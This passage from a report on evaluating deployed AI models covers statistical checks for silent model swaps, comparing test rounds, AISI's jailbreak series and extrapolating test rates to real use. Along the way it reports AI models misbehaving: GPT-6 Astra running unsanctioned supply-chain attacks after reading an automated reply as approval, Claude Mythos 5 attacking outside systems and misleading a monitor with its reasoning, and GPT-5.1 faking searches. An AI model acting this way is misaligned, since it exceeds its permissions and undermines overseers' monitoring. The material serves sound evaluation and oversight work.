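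The 2026 study avoids that requirement. Chauvin and colleagues searched for short inputs after which a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two next words. A tiny change to the model usually makes one of them more likely. After taking 50 reference samples for each of up to five such inputs, they needed only three new samples per input for each check. They monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which said that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. Customers who had not read the changelog were unknowingly using a model they had not chosen.

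### Testing whether two services run the same model

The company that runs a model can usually consult its own logs. The letting agencies' supplier cannot see OpenAI's logs, and an evaluator who reaches an open model through a hosting company cannot see the host's. Both can use a statistical test of the model's identity instead.

Gao and colleagues compare answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy, or from the same service at an earlier date. The tester sends the same prompts to both, typically 20 to 25 prompts with about 10 answers to each. The similarity of two answers to a prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same character. The test then calculates:

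distance = (average similarity within the trusted answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

If both groups of answers come from the same model, the three averages are nearly equal and the distance is close to zero. To check whether a distance is larger than chance would produce, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate the distance. If the real distance is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, the service probably differs from the trusted copy.

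In simulations, the test caught a typical alteration, such as compressing the model to save computing power, 77% of the time with about 250 answers from each side. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial Llama services in summer 2024 and flagged 11, for less than a dollar per audit. One Perplexity service's answers differed from those of Meta's original model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But a flagged service isn't necessarily worse, since the size of the difference correlated only moderately with differences in coding accuracy.

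A dishonest host could make detection harder by swapping the model on only some requests. For this case, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends test prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that the host cannot single them out. Honest hosts also make detection harder, because they choose their own temperature (the randomness of the output), repetition penalties and default instructions, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that when adapted versions of the two earlier tests had to tolerate this variation, they had essentially no chance of detecting a swap on 10% of 200 requests.

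API-TAIL's own method needs the genuine model's weights, so it cannot be used for models such as GPT and Claude, whose weights are secret. It measures how improbable each answer is under the genuine model, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that still stand out. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 7% on the 26 honest services in the main trial. However, with the hosts' default sampling settings, it never detected a 10% swap to one older release served from the developer's own platform. With fixed settings and short answers, it detected that swap 42% of the time.

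Evaluators would benefit from running an inexpensive check of the model's identity at the start and end of a test. A downstream firm can run one daily and rerun a few important tests when the check indicates a possible change.

### Carrying a finding over to a successor

Providers replace models faster than evaluators can test them, so most recorded findings are soon about an earlier model. The most developed rule for relying on old evidence is the "similarly safe or safer model" test in Appendix 2.2 of the Code, which can also exempt a model from outside evaluation. The signatory compares the successor with a reference model on risk scenarios and lightweight benchmarks, and considers any known differences relevant to the risk.

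The reference model must either have gone through a full risk assessment, with a Model Report submitted to the AI Office, or have reached the market before the Code was published. The signatory also needs detailed knowledge of that model and no other reason to believe its risks are unacceptable. Signatories must leave a safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in the successor's Model Report. If the reference model later loses its status, they have six months to find another or complete the work they skipped.

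Requiring a fully assessed reference is sensible because a provider could otherwise compare each model with the one just before it, and a series of negligible increases could add up to a large one. But the exception for older models weakens this protection, since some of them may never have been fully assessed.

A more serious weakness is that light benchmarks mostly measure ability, while many findings concern behaviour or safeguards. A set of exam questions would not reveal the UK institute's finding that GPT-6 Astra took more unsanctioned attack actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. The condition about known differences covers behaviour and safeguards, but a provider that has not looked for differences will not know of any. The provider also makes the judgement itself, and the test covers only systemic risks.

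For findings in general, a provider can use a simpler rule that treats good and bad news differently. It should assume that a bad finding applies to the successor until a rerun of the evaluator's test comes out clean. A reassuring finding should lapse when the successor is released, unless all of the following hold:

- the successor scores no higher on tests of the relevant ability, under the same settings;
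- its tools, instructions and safeguards are the same in every respect that could affect the finding;
- a small sample of the original test gives the same result.

Reopening findings for each new version will waste some effort on flaws that are already gone, but closing a finding while the flaw remains usually does more harm. Firms that release a new build every week can't rerun every test, so they should choose which findings to reopen based on what changed. New system instructions are a reason to recheck refusals and tone, but not a capability that the evaluator measured without any system instructions.

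### First triage

Triage begins by reproducing the finding on the live version and, if it still exists, the tested one. Reports that may involve child sexual abuse material are an exception, since even possessing the evidence can be illegal. The form that Longpre and colleagues designed asks about such material at the start and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. A provider's staff should not try to reproduce the finding or copy its evidence, and should hand the report to whoever handles these cases under the law.

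If the fault appears only on the old version, the provider can give it lower priority but should find out what removed it, because an accidental fix can disappear in the next update. If it appears on neither version, the usual causes are a wrong setting in the record and too few attempts. A fault that occurs in one answer in ten has a 59% chance of not appearing in five attempts. It takes 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

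The provider should then merge duplicate reports, since one flaw may arrive through a bug bounty, a newspaper and a leaderboard in the same week. It should give them a single case but keep each record, because the reports may concern different versions and together show how widely the flaw occurs. It should merge reports only if they seem to share a cause. For example, one wrong notice period may come from an old document in an agency's files and another from the model's training data. If the training data is the cause, the supplier should also tell the model's maker. It should not assume that someone else will, as Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass flaw reports on to competitors.

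Ranking depends on severity (the worst harm that could plausibly follow) and reach (the share of users on the affected versions and routes). Severity should usually count for more. For example, a trick that extracts tenants' bank details through one little-used portal comes before an outdated notice period that every agency sees. A rough estimate of reach is enough at this point. An imminent publication date is a reason to move a case up if the details would help attackers.

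Each case needs one named owner with the authority to change the affected part of the product. The Code describes a suitable arrangement for systemic risks, in which executives in charge of areas such as research or product own the risks and delegate to operational managers. Another executive, who does not run those areas, supports and monitors the work. A small firm can apply the same separation by having someone other than the owner approve closing a case. In the invented record, the owner is the head of document search, who has 13 days before the charity publishes.

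## Comparing successive rounds

Many findings come from evaluators who repeat a test. If an evaluator reports that an assistant did worse in May than in January, the provider's engineers will look for something they broke, but the score may have dropped for reasons that have little to do with the product.

### Why a score changes

| What changed | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The system | A new model, instruction or filter | Run the old and new versions side by side |
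| The test | The evaluator swaps out some questions | Compare only the questions common to both rounds |
| The evaluator's skill | The testers learn a new attack | Try the new attack on the old version |
| The settings | More reasoning effort or a bigger budget | Rerun with the recorded settings |
| Chance | The assistant refuses a request on Monday and answers it on Tuesday | Repeat the test and calculate an interval |

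A model's score can rise between rounds because evaluators got better at testing it, and a reader who sees only the scores would credit the model with the gain. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's staff spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, including its instructions and tools. The model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved software, it also reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the computing power it needed with a basic version.

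Companies also change their own tests. OpenAI merged its categories for hate and harassment and renamed another in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that family of models. It warns readers not to compare the scores directly with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time.

By chance, two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations. Seemingly identical runs can also diverge because of rounding differences between types of hardware (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026).

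### Designing rounds for comparison

The evaluator can rule out most of these causes in advance. Each round should include a fixed core of questions, with the same wording and settings every time. This lets the evaluator see which answers changed as well as how many.

Each round also needs some fresh questions, because a provider may learn to handle the core questions without improving in general. The fresh questions should be as hard as the core ones. For example, an evaluator could write 1,000 questions at the outset, pick the core at random, keep the rest secret, and draw 100 of those at random for each round.

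The evaluator should retest the old version alongside the new one. Suppose 12 attacks succeed against the January version and 20 against the new version in May. If the evaluator reruns the January version in May and 18 attacks now succeed, better attacks or different scoring probably account for most of the rise. If the count is still 12, the new version is the more likely cause. This only works if the provider keeps the old version available. OpenAI reruns earlier models for each system card but uses their latest snapshots, so the GPT-5.5 in the July 2026 comparison may differ slightly from the version it tested at launch.

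AISI compared three models in its September 2026 test for unsanctioned attacks. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). But models can face different conditions in the same test. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The two older models never asked, so they never got that reply. The reply may explain some of the rise, but finding out how much would require reading the transcripts.

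Finally, the evaluator should keep the scoring fixed. Another language model often marks the answers, and this judge can also change. *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends setting aside some human-marked answers and having the current judge re-mark them at regular intervals. The answers stay the same, so if the judge's marks move away from the human ones, the judge must have changed. An evaluator who has to replace the judge can have the new one re-mark the stored January answers.

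Running the whole test twice on one unchanged version is also useful, because any difference between the two runs is noise. A difference of similar size between the January and May rounds is then only weak evidence of a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test in its method.

### A worked example

An evaluator sends the same 400 prohibited requests to an assistant in each round. The assistant gives prohibited help on 12 of them (3%) in January and 20 (5%) in May, which a newspaper could accurately report as a rise of two thirds.

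The simplest analysis treats the two rounds as separate samples. The difference, d, is the May rate minus the January rate:

d = p₂ − p₁ = 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points

The standard error measures how much this difference would typically vary by chance. For each round, multiply the success rate by the failure rate and divide by the number of requests, n. Then add the two results and take the square root:

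SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = √[(0.03 × 0.97)/400 + (0.05 × 0.95)/400] ≈ 0.0138

The 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference:

d ± 1.96 × SE = 0.02 ± 0.027, or about −0.7 to 4.7 points

The data are therefore compatible with a slight improvement, no change, or a rise to well over twice the January rate.

This analysis ignores the fact that the requests were the same in both rounds. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question instead. Suppose the answers break down as follows:

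| | Helped in May | Refused in May | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped in January | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Refused in January | 11 | 377 | 388 |
| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

Only the 14 requests with different outcomes carry information about a change. If the assistant was really no better or worse, each of them was as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The paired exact test, also known as McNemar's exact test, gives the probability that 14 fair tosses would split 3 to 11 or more unevenly, in either direction. With b as the smaller count, c as the larger, and C(n, i) as the number of ways to choose i items from n:

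p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, b)] / 2^(b + c)

p = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91 + 364) / 16,384 ≈ 0.057

If nothing had changed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 6% chance that nothing changed.

The paired data also give a narrower interval. Its standard error is √[b + c − (c − b)²/n]/n, about 0.93 points, which puts the rise between 0.2 and 3.8 points. This interval barely excludes zero, while the exact test's p-value is just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The two results differ because the interval relies on an approximation that is unreliable with only 14 changes. Either way, the provider has enough reason to read the 11 new failures, which takes very little effort.

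#### How many requests are enough

A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. With 400 separate requests per round, the power to tell 3% from 5% is only about 30%. The number needed in each round for 80% power is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

To find how many requests each round needs, the evaluator multiplies each round's success rate by its failure rate, adds the two products, multiplies the sum by 7.84, and divides by the square of the difference to be detected. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 3% and 5%, this gives 7.84 × 0.0766 / 0.0004, or about 1,500 requests per round. If the evaluator reuses the same requests and outcomes change as often as in the example, about 700 are enough.

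Showing that nothing changed takes even more data. "No significant difference" can mean that the test was too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence bounds, which set in advance the largest change that still counts as no change. With a bound of 1 percentage point, the evaluator could call the assistant stable only if the whole confidence interval for the change lay between −1 and 1. If the success rate were 3% and the assistant really was stable, the evaluator would need roughly 6,000 separate requests per round to have an 80% chance of showing it.

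### Similar prompts and repeated trials

The formulas above assume that each request is an independent piece of evidence. Test sets often break this assumption because evaluators write several versions of one idea. An assistant that refuses one wording will probably refuse the next, so the answers come in clusters. The design effect shows how much this matters:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of requests in each cluster, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the answers within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 400 requests are 80 ideas in five wordings each (m = 5) and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 400 requests give about as much information as 133 independent ones. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 3, and the interval of −0.7 to 4.7 widens to about −2.7 to 6.7.

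An evaluator who does not know ρ can resample whole ideas:

1. Draw 80 ideas at random from the 80, allowing repeats.
2. For each idea drawn, keep all five wordings and their results from both rounds.
3. Calculate the change between rounds.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Published results often ignore clustering. *evalci* cites work by Miller in which the correct standard errors could be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

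Clustering also affects how the provider should read the 11 new failures. If nine of them are versions of one trick, the evidence that the assistant has become less safe in general is much weaker than the p-value suggests, although the engineers now know which trick to look at.

Ten attempts at each of 40 requests give 400 results, but they cover only 40 requests. For most of its automated tests, AISI gives each model 10 attempts at each task and calculates a success rate for the task. It then calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of these rates by the square root of the number of tasks, not the number of attempts. To compare two rounds, an evaluator can subtract each request's success rate in the earlier round from its rate in the later one and apply the same formula to the differences.

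For a fixed budget, testing more requests with fewer attempts at each usually gives a better estimate of the average. Repeated attempts are better for learning how reliably a particular attack works, which matters because attackers can try again. A request that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten attempts.

### False alarms when watching many scores

At the usual 5% threshold, a test of an unchanged system raises a false alarm up to one time in 20. A provider that makes 12 independent comparisons a year has up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. If it tests 20 independent measures in one round, the chance is up to 64%.

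OpenAI disclosed that its comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 on simulated ChatGPT traffic used a 10% significance threshold with no correction for the number of categories. The comparison flagged a 40% increase in prohibited sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07%, and a fall of about 40% in prohibited mental health responses. That threshold would flag up to one in ten unchanged categories, so either result could be a false alarm. A loose threshold is reasonable for deciding what to look at next, but not for announcing a change.

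The simplest correction for multiple comparisons is to divide the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 measures and a threshold of 0.05, each measure would need a p-value below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but it also makes real changes harder to detect. Providers can reduce this problem by naming two or three main measures in advance, correcting only for those, and treating the others as leads to investigate.

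Continuous monitoring makes false alarms more likely. *Who Drifted* examined the common practice of retesting an AI judge against human markers whenever a new result arrives. With a 5% threshold, this raised an alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

#### Control charts

One remedy is the control chart. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (2025) describes such charts as a long-standing basic tool for detecting changes in a process over time. For success rates, the evaluator takes the average, p̄, of earlier rounds without known changes, plots each new round, and draws limits three standard errors above and below the average:

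limits = p̄ ± 3 × √[p̄(1 − p̄)/n]

With an average success rate of 3% and 400 requests per round, the limits are about 0.4% and 5.6%. A round with 2 to 22 successes is within them, so May's 20 would not raise an alarm. An unchanged assistant's results would fall outside the limits in about three rounds per thousand, so the chance of a false alarm over 12 rounds drops to about 3%.

The drawback is that control charts are slow to detect a real change. If the true rate had risen to 5%, each round would have only slightly more than a one-in-four chance of crossing the upper limit. Many users therefore add a second rule, such as an alarm after eight rounds in a row above the average, though each extra rule causes some additional false alarms.

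The formula for the limits assumes a new random sample of requests in each round. If the requests stay the same, scores vary less and the formula's limits are too wide, so it is better to set them from repeated runs of one unchanged version. A chart also needs a baseline of perhaps 20 rounds, or nearly two years of monthly tests. A provider can instead chart a small automated test that it runs every day, and analyse the outside evaluator's less frequent rounds as pairs.

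Charts can also track measures other than success rates, such as answer length. For these, *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of values. An average can hide a shift from medium-length answers to a mixture of very short and very long ones.

*Who Drifted* uses a newer method, the e-process, which is a running measure of the evidence for a change. It starts at 1 and, if nothing has changed, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often someone checks it. That suits a team that looks at its dashboard every morning, though control charts are easier to explain to managers.

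### How a series decays

Even a well-designed series becomes less informative with age. Questions leak when evaluators publish them, share transcripts with the provider, or send them to a service that stores its traffic. The questions may then end up in the training data of a later model, which can do well because it has seen the answers. The Code of Practice limits training on evaluators' questions, but those limits cannot stop anyone from copying the questions onto a public website.

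Engineers can also train for the test without being dishonest. Once a provider learns which 20 requests succeeded, it will naturally fix those. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to ignore its rules.) OpenAI also retests known jailbreaks. This is good practice, but a high score on known attacks is weaker evidence of how a model will handle attacks that nobody has tried yet.

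Fresh requests make this kind of decay visible. If the success rate on the core falls from 5% to 1% while the rate on fresh requests stays at 5%, the provider has probably fixed little beyond the core requests. The evaluator should then retire the core, or at least stop reporting it as the main result.

Scores near the ceiling cause a different problem, because a test that every model passes cannot rank them. OpenAI introduced harder tests of prohibited content because its standard ones had become relatively saturated, and it built them from cases that its existing models handled badly. But a model sometimes fails a case by chance and would do better if asked again, so some of the apparent progress on such a set can come from having selected those chance failures. Rerunning the older models on the set shows how much of the progress is due to this effect.

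AISI reached a ceiling in its series on cyber ability. The series estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long human experts would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks, even with a cap on their computing budget. Without the cap, AISI could not have calculated reliable estimates.

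A replacement test can go from too hard to too easy in one step, as AISI's simulated company network did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), yet Engadget reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it finished. The success rate no longer distinguishes the two newer models, but time and cost still do. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper, with a median run of about 15 hours and $168.

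Evaluators should introduce a harder test while the old one can still distinguish between models, and run both on the same model version for at least one round so that the two series of results can be linked. Without this overlap, the new results form a separate series, and evaluators should mark the break on any graph.

### AISI's safeguard series

The UK institute's repeated attacks on companies' safeguards are one of the best-known series of this kind. The government published the first and so far only edition of the trends report on 18 December 2025, according to the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The report draws on two years of tests of more than 30 of the most advanced AI systems.

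In the safeguard tests, unlike the 400-request example, AISI's experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of malicious requests. To count, the attack must extract prohibited information about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide. The main measure is how long the experts take to find such an attack.

The headline comparison covers attempts to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, which AISI does not name. The experts broke the first in 10 minutes using a vulnerability that was already public. The second took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. The 40-fold increase in the government's announcement refers to this difference in time. The finished attacks worked about equally well, so the improvement was in the effort needed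 to develop them.

Other results in the report show how uneven the protection was:

- **Systems:** Some recent systems gave way to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours.
- **Types of request:** Protection was much weaker outside biological misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, the speaker says that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests.
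- **Access:** AISI found systems with public weights especially hard to protect, since users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off its filters.

AISI also compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Test scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work companies put into them.

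These results are evidence that a company can make its safeguards much harder to defeat, though AISI still got past those of every system. They are weak evidence of a general trend, because the comparison covers only two systems and AISI chose one of the most heavily defended types of request. A 40-fold increase in expert time also does not mean that the risk fell 40-fold because, as AISI notes, the test does not measure whether the model's information is accurate or usable by a novice.

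The figure of 40 is also much less precise than a rate such as 3% of 400 requests, because it compares just one search with another. If a jailbreak were equally likely to be found in every minute of searching, two search times that differ by a factor of 40 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to about 1,600. Expert searches are probably more predictable than that, so the real uncertainty should be smaller. A public attack also no longer worked as a shortcut, which suggests a real improvement.

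Later rounds are hard to add to the series. In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes several rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI made improvements in response. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours, and expected further testing to find similar ones.

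The figures of seven hours in 2025 and six hours in 2026 are not directly comparable, because the first concerns biology and the second cyberattacks. For GPT-5.6, the testers could also read the exact wording of the safety policies and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. Unlike real attackers, they saw live how OpenAI's filters labelled each message. That access helps testers find flaws, but it shortens the search by an unknown amount.

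A provider that wants stronger evidence of a trend could ask several testers to attack the old and new versions separately, in random order, with the same access and time limit. It should also record the cost of a successful attack, which is easier to compare than expert hours. For example, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that reliable jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

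## What a test result shows about behaviour in use

Suppose the evaluator in the 400-request example retests the old version, reads the transcripts and confirms that the assistant now gives prohibited help on 5% of the test requests. The provider still doesn't know how often its customers get such help. The evaluator wrote the requests, sent each one once, and may have used an API that lacks the app's filters. Such differences between the test and real use limit the result's external validity, meaning how far it holds outside the test.

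### Three claims that sound alike

A headline such as "Assistant helps with prohibited requests" could mean that the assistant is able to help with them, that it does so at some rate in tests, or that it does so at some rate in use.

One verified example from an identified version is enough to show that the assistant can do something, however contrived the prompt. Failing to find an example proves much less, because a tester with more skill or a bigger budget might have found one.

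Measuring a success rate in a test requires a defined set of requests, a known number of attempts, fixed settings and consistent scoring. With 20 successes in 400 attempts, the rate is 5% and the 95% interval runs from about 3.3% to 7.6%. That interval covers only chance variation on similar requests. Another evaluator using a set of 400 more cleverly written requests might measure 30% on the same assistant, and both figures would be correct.

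To estimate how often a behaviour occurs in use, someone has to sample real conversations or give good reasons for thinking that the test requests resemble them. Outside evaluators can rarely see real conversations, so reports of their work often apply the test rate to public use without comment.

### An estimate for 20 million conversations a day

Assume that people hold 20 million conversations a day with the assistant, and that one in 10,000 contains a request of the kind the evaluator tested. Then:

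successes per day = conversations × share with such a request × success rate

= 20,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 = 100

The answer is 50 if real requests succeed half as often as the evaluator's, and 500 if they succeed five times as often. Sampling error in the test would only move the answer between about 65 and 150, so a bigger test of the same kind would not help much, and the provider needs to learn more about real requests.

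| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| There are 20 million conversations a day | The provider can count them, but an outsider has to guess |
| One in 10,000 contains such a request | The filter that counts them may miss reworded requests and flag innocent ones |
| Real requests succeed as often as test requests | Customers may ask more clumsily than the evaluator, or more cleverly |
| Each person tries once | Three independent attempts at 5% each give a 14% chance of success, or about 285 people a day |
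| Customers use the tested version | A cheaper model may handle most conversations |
| All successes matter equally | Some answers will be wrong, or no better than a web search |

Errors in these assumptions multiply. If the estimated share of such requests could be off by a factor of three in either direction, and the success rate by a factor of five, the daily figure could be anything from 7 to 1,500. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting only 100. The provider can narrow the estimate of the share first, since its own logs contain the evidence.

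### Repeated questions and rare failures

A test that asks each question once gives a poor idea of what a regular customer experiences. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and with four tries allowed they succeeded at least once on every family. Their average was 85.8% when success had to be consistent across repeated tries and variants.

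Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on perception than on text. A provider whose product reads photographs of meters or forms should take that seriously, even if its model scores very well elsewhere.

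The test's error rates do not carry over to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, and they left out tools and longer conversations. But their result is good evidence that a high single-try score can hide unreliability. If a model has a 97% chance of answering a question correctly each time, a customer who asks that question every day for a month has only a 40% chance of never getting a wrong answer.

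Failures can also be too rare for a test to catch. If each of the 2,000 daily requests in the estimate had a one-in-1,000 chance of success, two would succeed on an average day, but a test of 400 such requests would produce no successes 67% of the time.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast such failures from small tests. Their method relies on the fact that a request which the model refuses today may have a small but measurable chance of working tomorrow. It has four steps:

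1. Estimate the probability p that each test request produces the unwanted behaviour, for example by sampling many answers to it.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use, read off the highest likely score, and convert it back to a probability.

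A test of 1,000 requests, for example, shows how the score rises from the top 1% of requests to the top 0.1%. Extending that trend gives a forecast for the top 0.001%, or the worst request in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested a forecasting method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response to any one of 90,000 requests, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across their wider set of trials, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the worse mistake here because they make the provider think the system is safer than it is.

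The method is hard for outsiders to use because sampling hundreds of answers per request is expensive, and the cheaper alternative needs log probabilities, which most hosted services do not return. It also assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same source. The researchers generated both in the same way, so they showed that the forecasts hold when the scale changes, but they did not test what happens when attackers change their approach after each refusal.

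### Conditions the test leaves out

Several differences between testing and use can make the real rate of a behaviour higher or lower than the test rate, and the provider should note the likely direction of each effect beside the finding.

A difference between the mix of requests in testing and in use is the easiest to correct for. Suppose 300 of the evaluator's 400 requests were direct questions, of which 4 succeeded, and 100 put the question inside a piece of fiction, of which 16 succeeded. If 95% of real requests are direct, the expected success rate in use is 2.1%, or about 41 successes a day at 2,000 requests a day. If half of them use fiction, it is 8.7%, or about 173 a day. To do this calculation, the provider needs the evaluator's results by type of request, not just an overall score.

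An instruction that works well at first can become less effective as a conversation gets longer. When Anthropic replayed a run in which Claude Mythos 5 was attacking outside systems, a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if three of the model's own turns came in between. A test that sends one message and scores one reply cannot detect this effect.

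A model with tools can fail in ways that cannot occur in a text-only test. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

Evaluators can cheaply close the language gap in a test by having fluent speakers translate a sample of the requests. If 10% of real requests came in languages where 30% succeed, and the rest succeeded at 5%, the overall rate would be 7.5%, or 150 successes a day from 2,000 requests. Without the translated sample, nobody would know whether the rate in those languages was 5%, 30% or 60%.

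The arithmetic does not hold for determined attackers, because their requests are neither random nor independent. If someone publishes a jailbreak that works on every request and 100 people each use it ten times in a day, they add 1,000 successes. That is ten times the original estimate, from a group too small to show up in the share of one in 10,000.

Safeguards outside the model usually make a released product safer than tests without them suggest. The Claude models that broke into real systems during cyber tests ran without the filters used on released products, as is standard for such tests. Anthropic later ran its cyber filters over the transcripts of the three main incidents and found that the filters would have blocked all three. A different safeguard, which reviews an agent's proposed actions one at a time, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's,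 but only 7% of an internal research model's.

Multiplying the test rate by the share of attempts that get past a filter gives a sound estimate of behaviour in use only if the filter and the model fail independently. In one case, Mythos 5 acted on the mistaken belief that everything was simulated, and its written reasoning led one of Anthropic's monitors to make the same mistake. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could see that reasoning and about half when the reasoning was removed.

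Finally, deployers change the system, as when a letting agency adds its own instructions. Jones and colleagues studied this variation by generating 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a Claude model different jobs and personalities. They then measured how likely the model was to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler forecasting model. Multiple-choice answers may differ from what a model does in real work, but the experiment suggests that a provider can sample deployers' instructions much as it samples requests.

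### Tests built from real conversations

A provider can avoid many of these gaps by using its own customers' conversations as the test. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI does this:

1. Draw a random sample of conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
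2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and measure the rate of each known kind.
4. After release, apply the same measurements to real traffic and check the predictions.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92%) where the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's test of challenging prompts, drawn from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, was correct in 7 of 13 (54%), close to the 50% expected from guessing.

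Most predicted rates were within two to five times the real ones. With a fivefold error, a provider that estimated 100 successes a day could really be seeing anywhere from 20 to 500, even if it had real conversations to work from. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on the calculator trick, where Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product, and calculated that with a perfect imitation of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5 times.

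For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, mainly because the model misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories. The method is useful for spotting the categories that do change. Rates also often varied more within a single release than between one model and the next, although updates to the system instructions may explain some of that. A provider that compares an outside finding with last quarter's average could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the new model.

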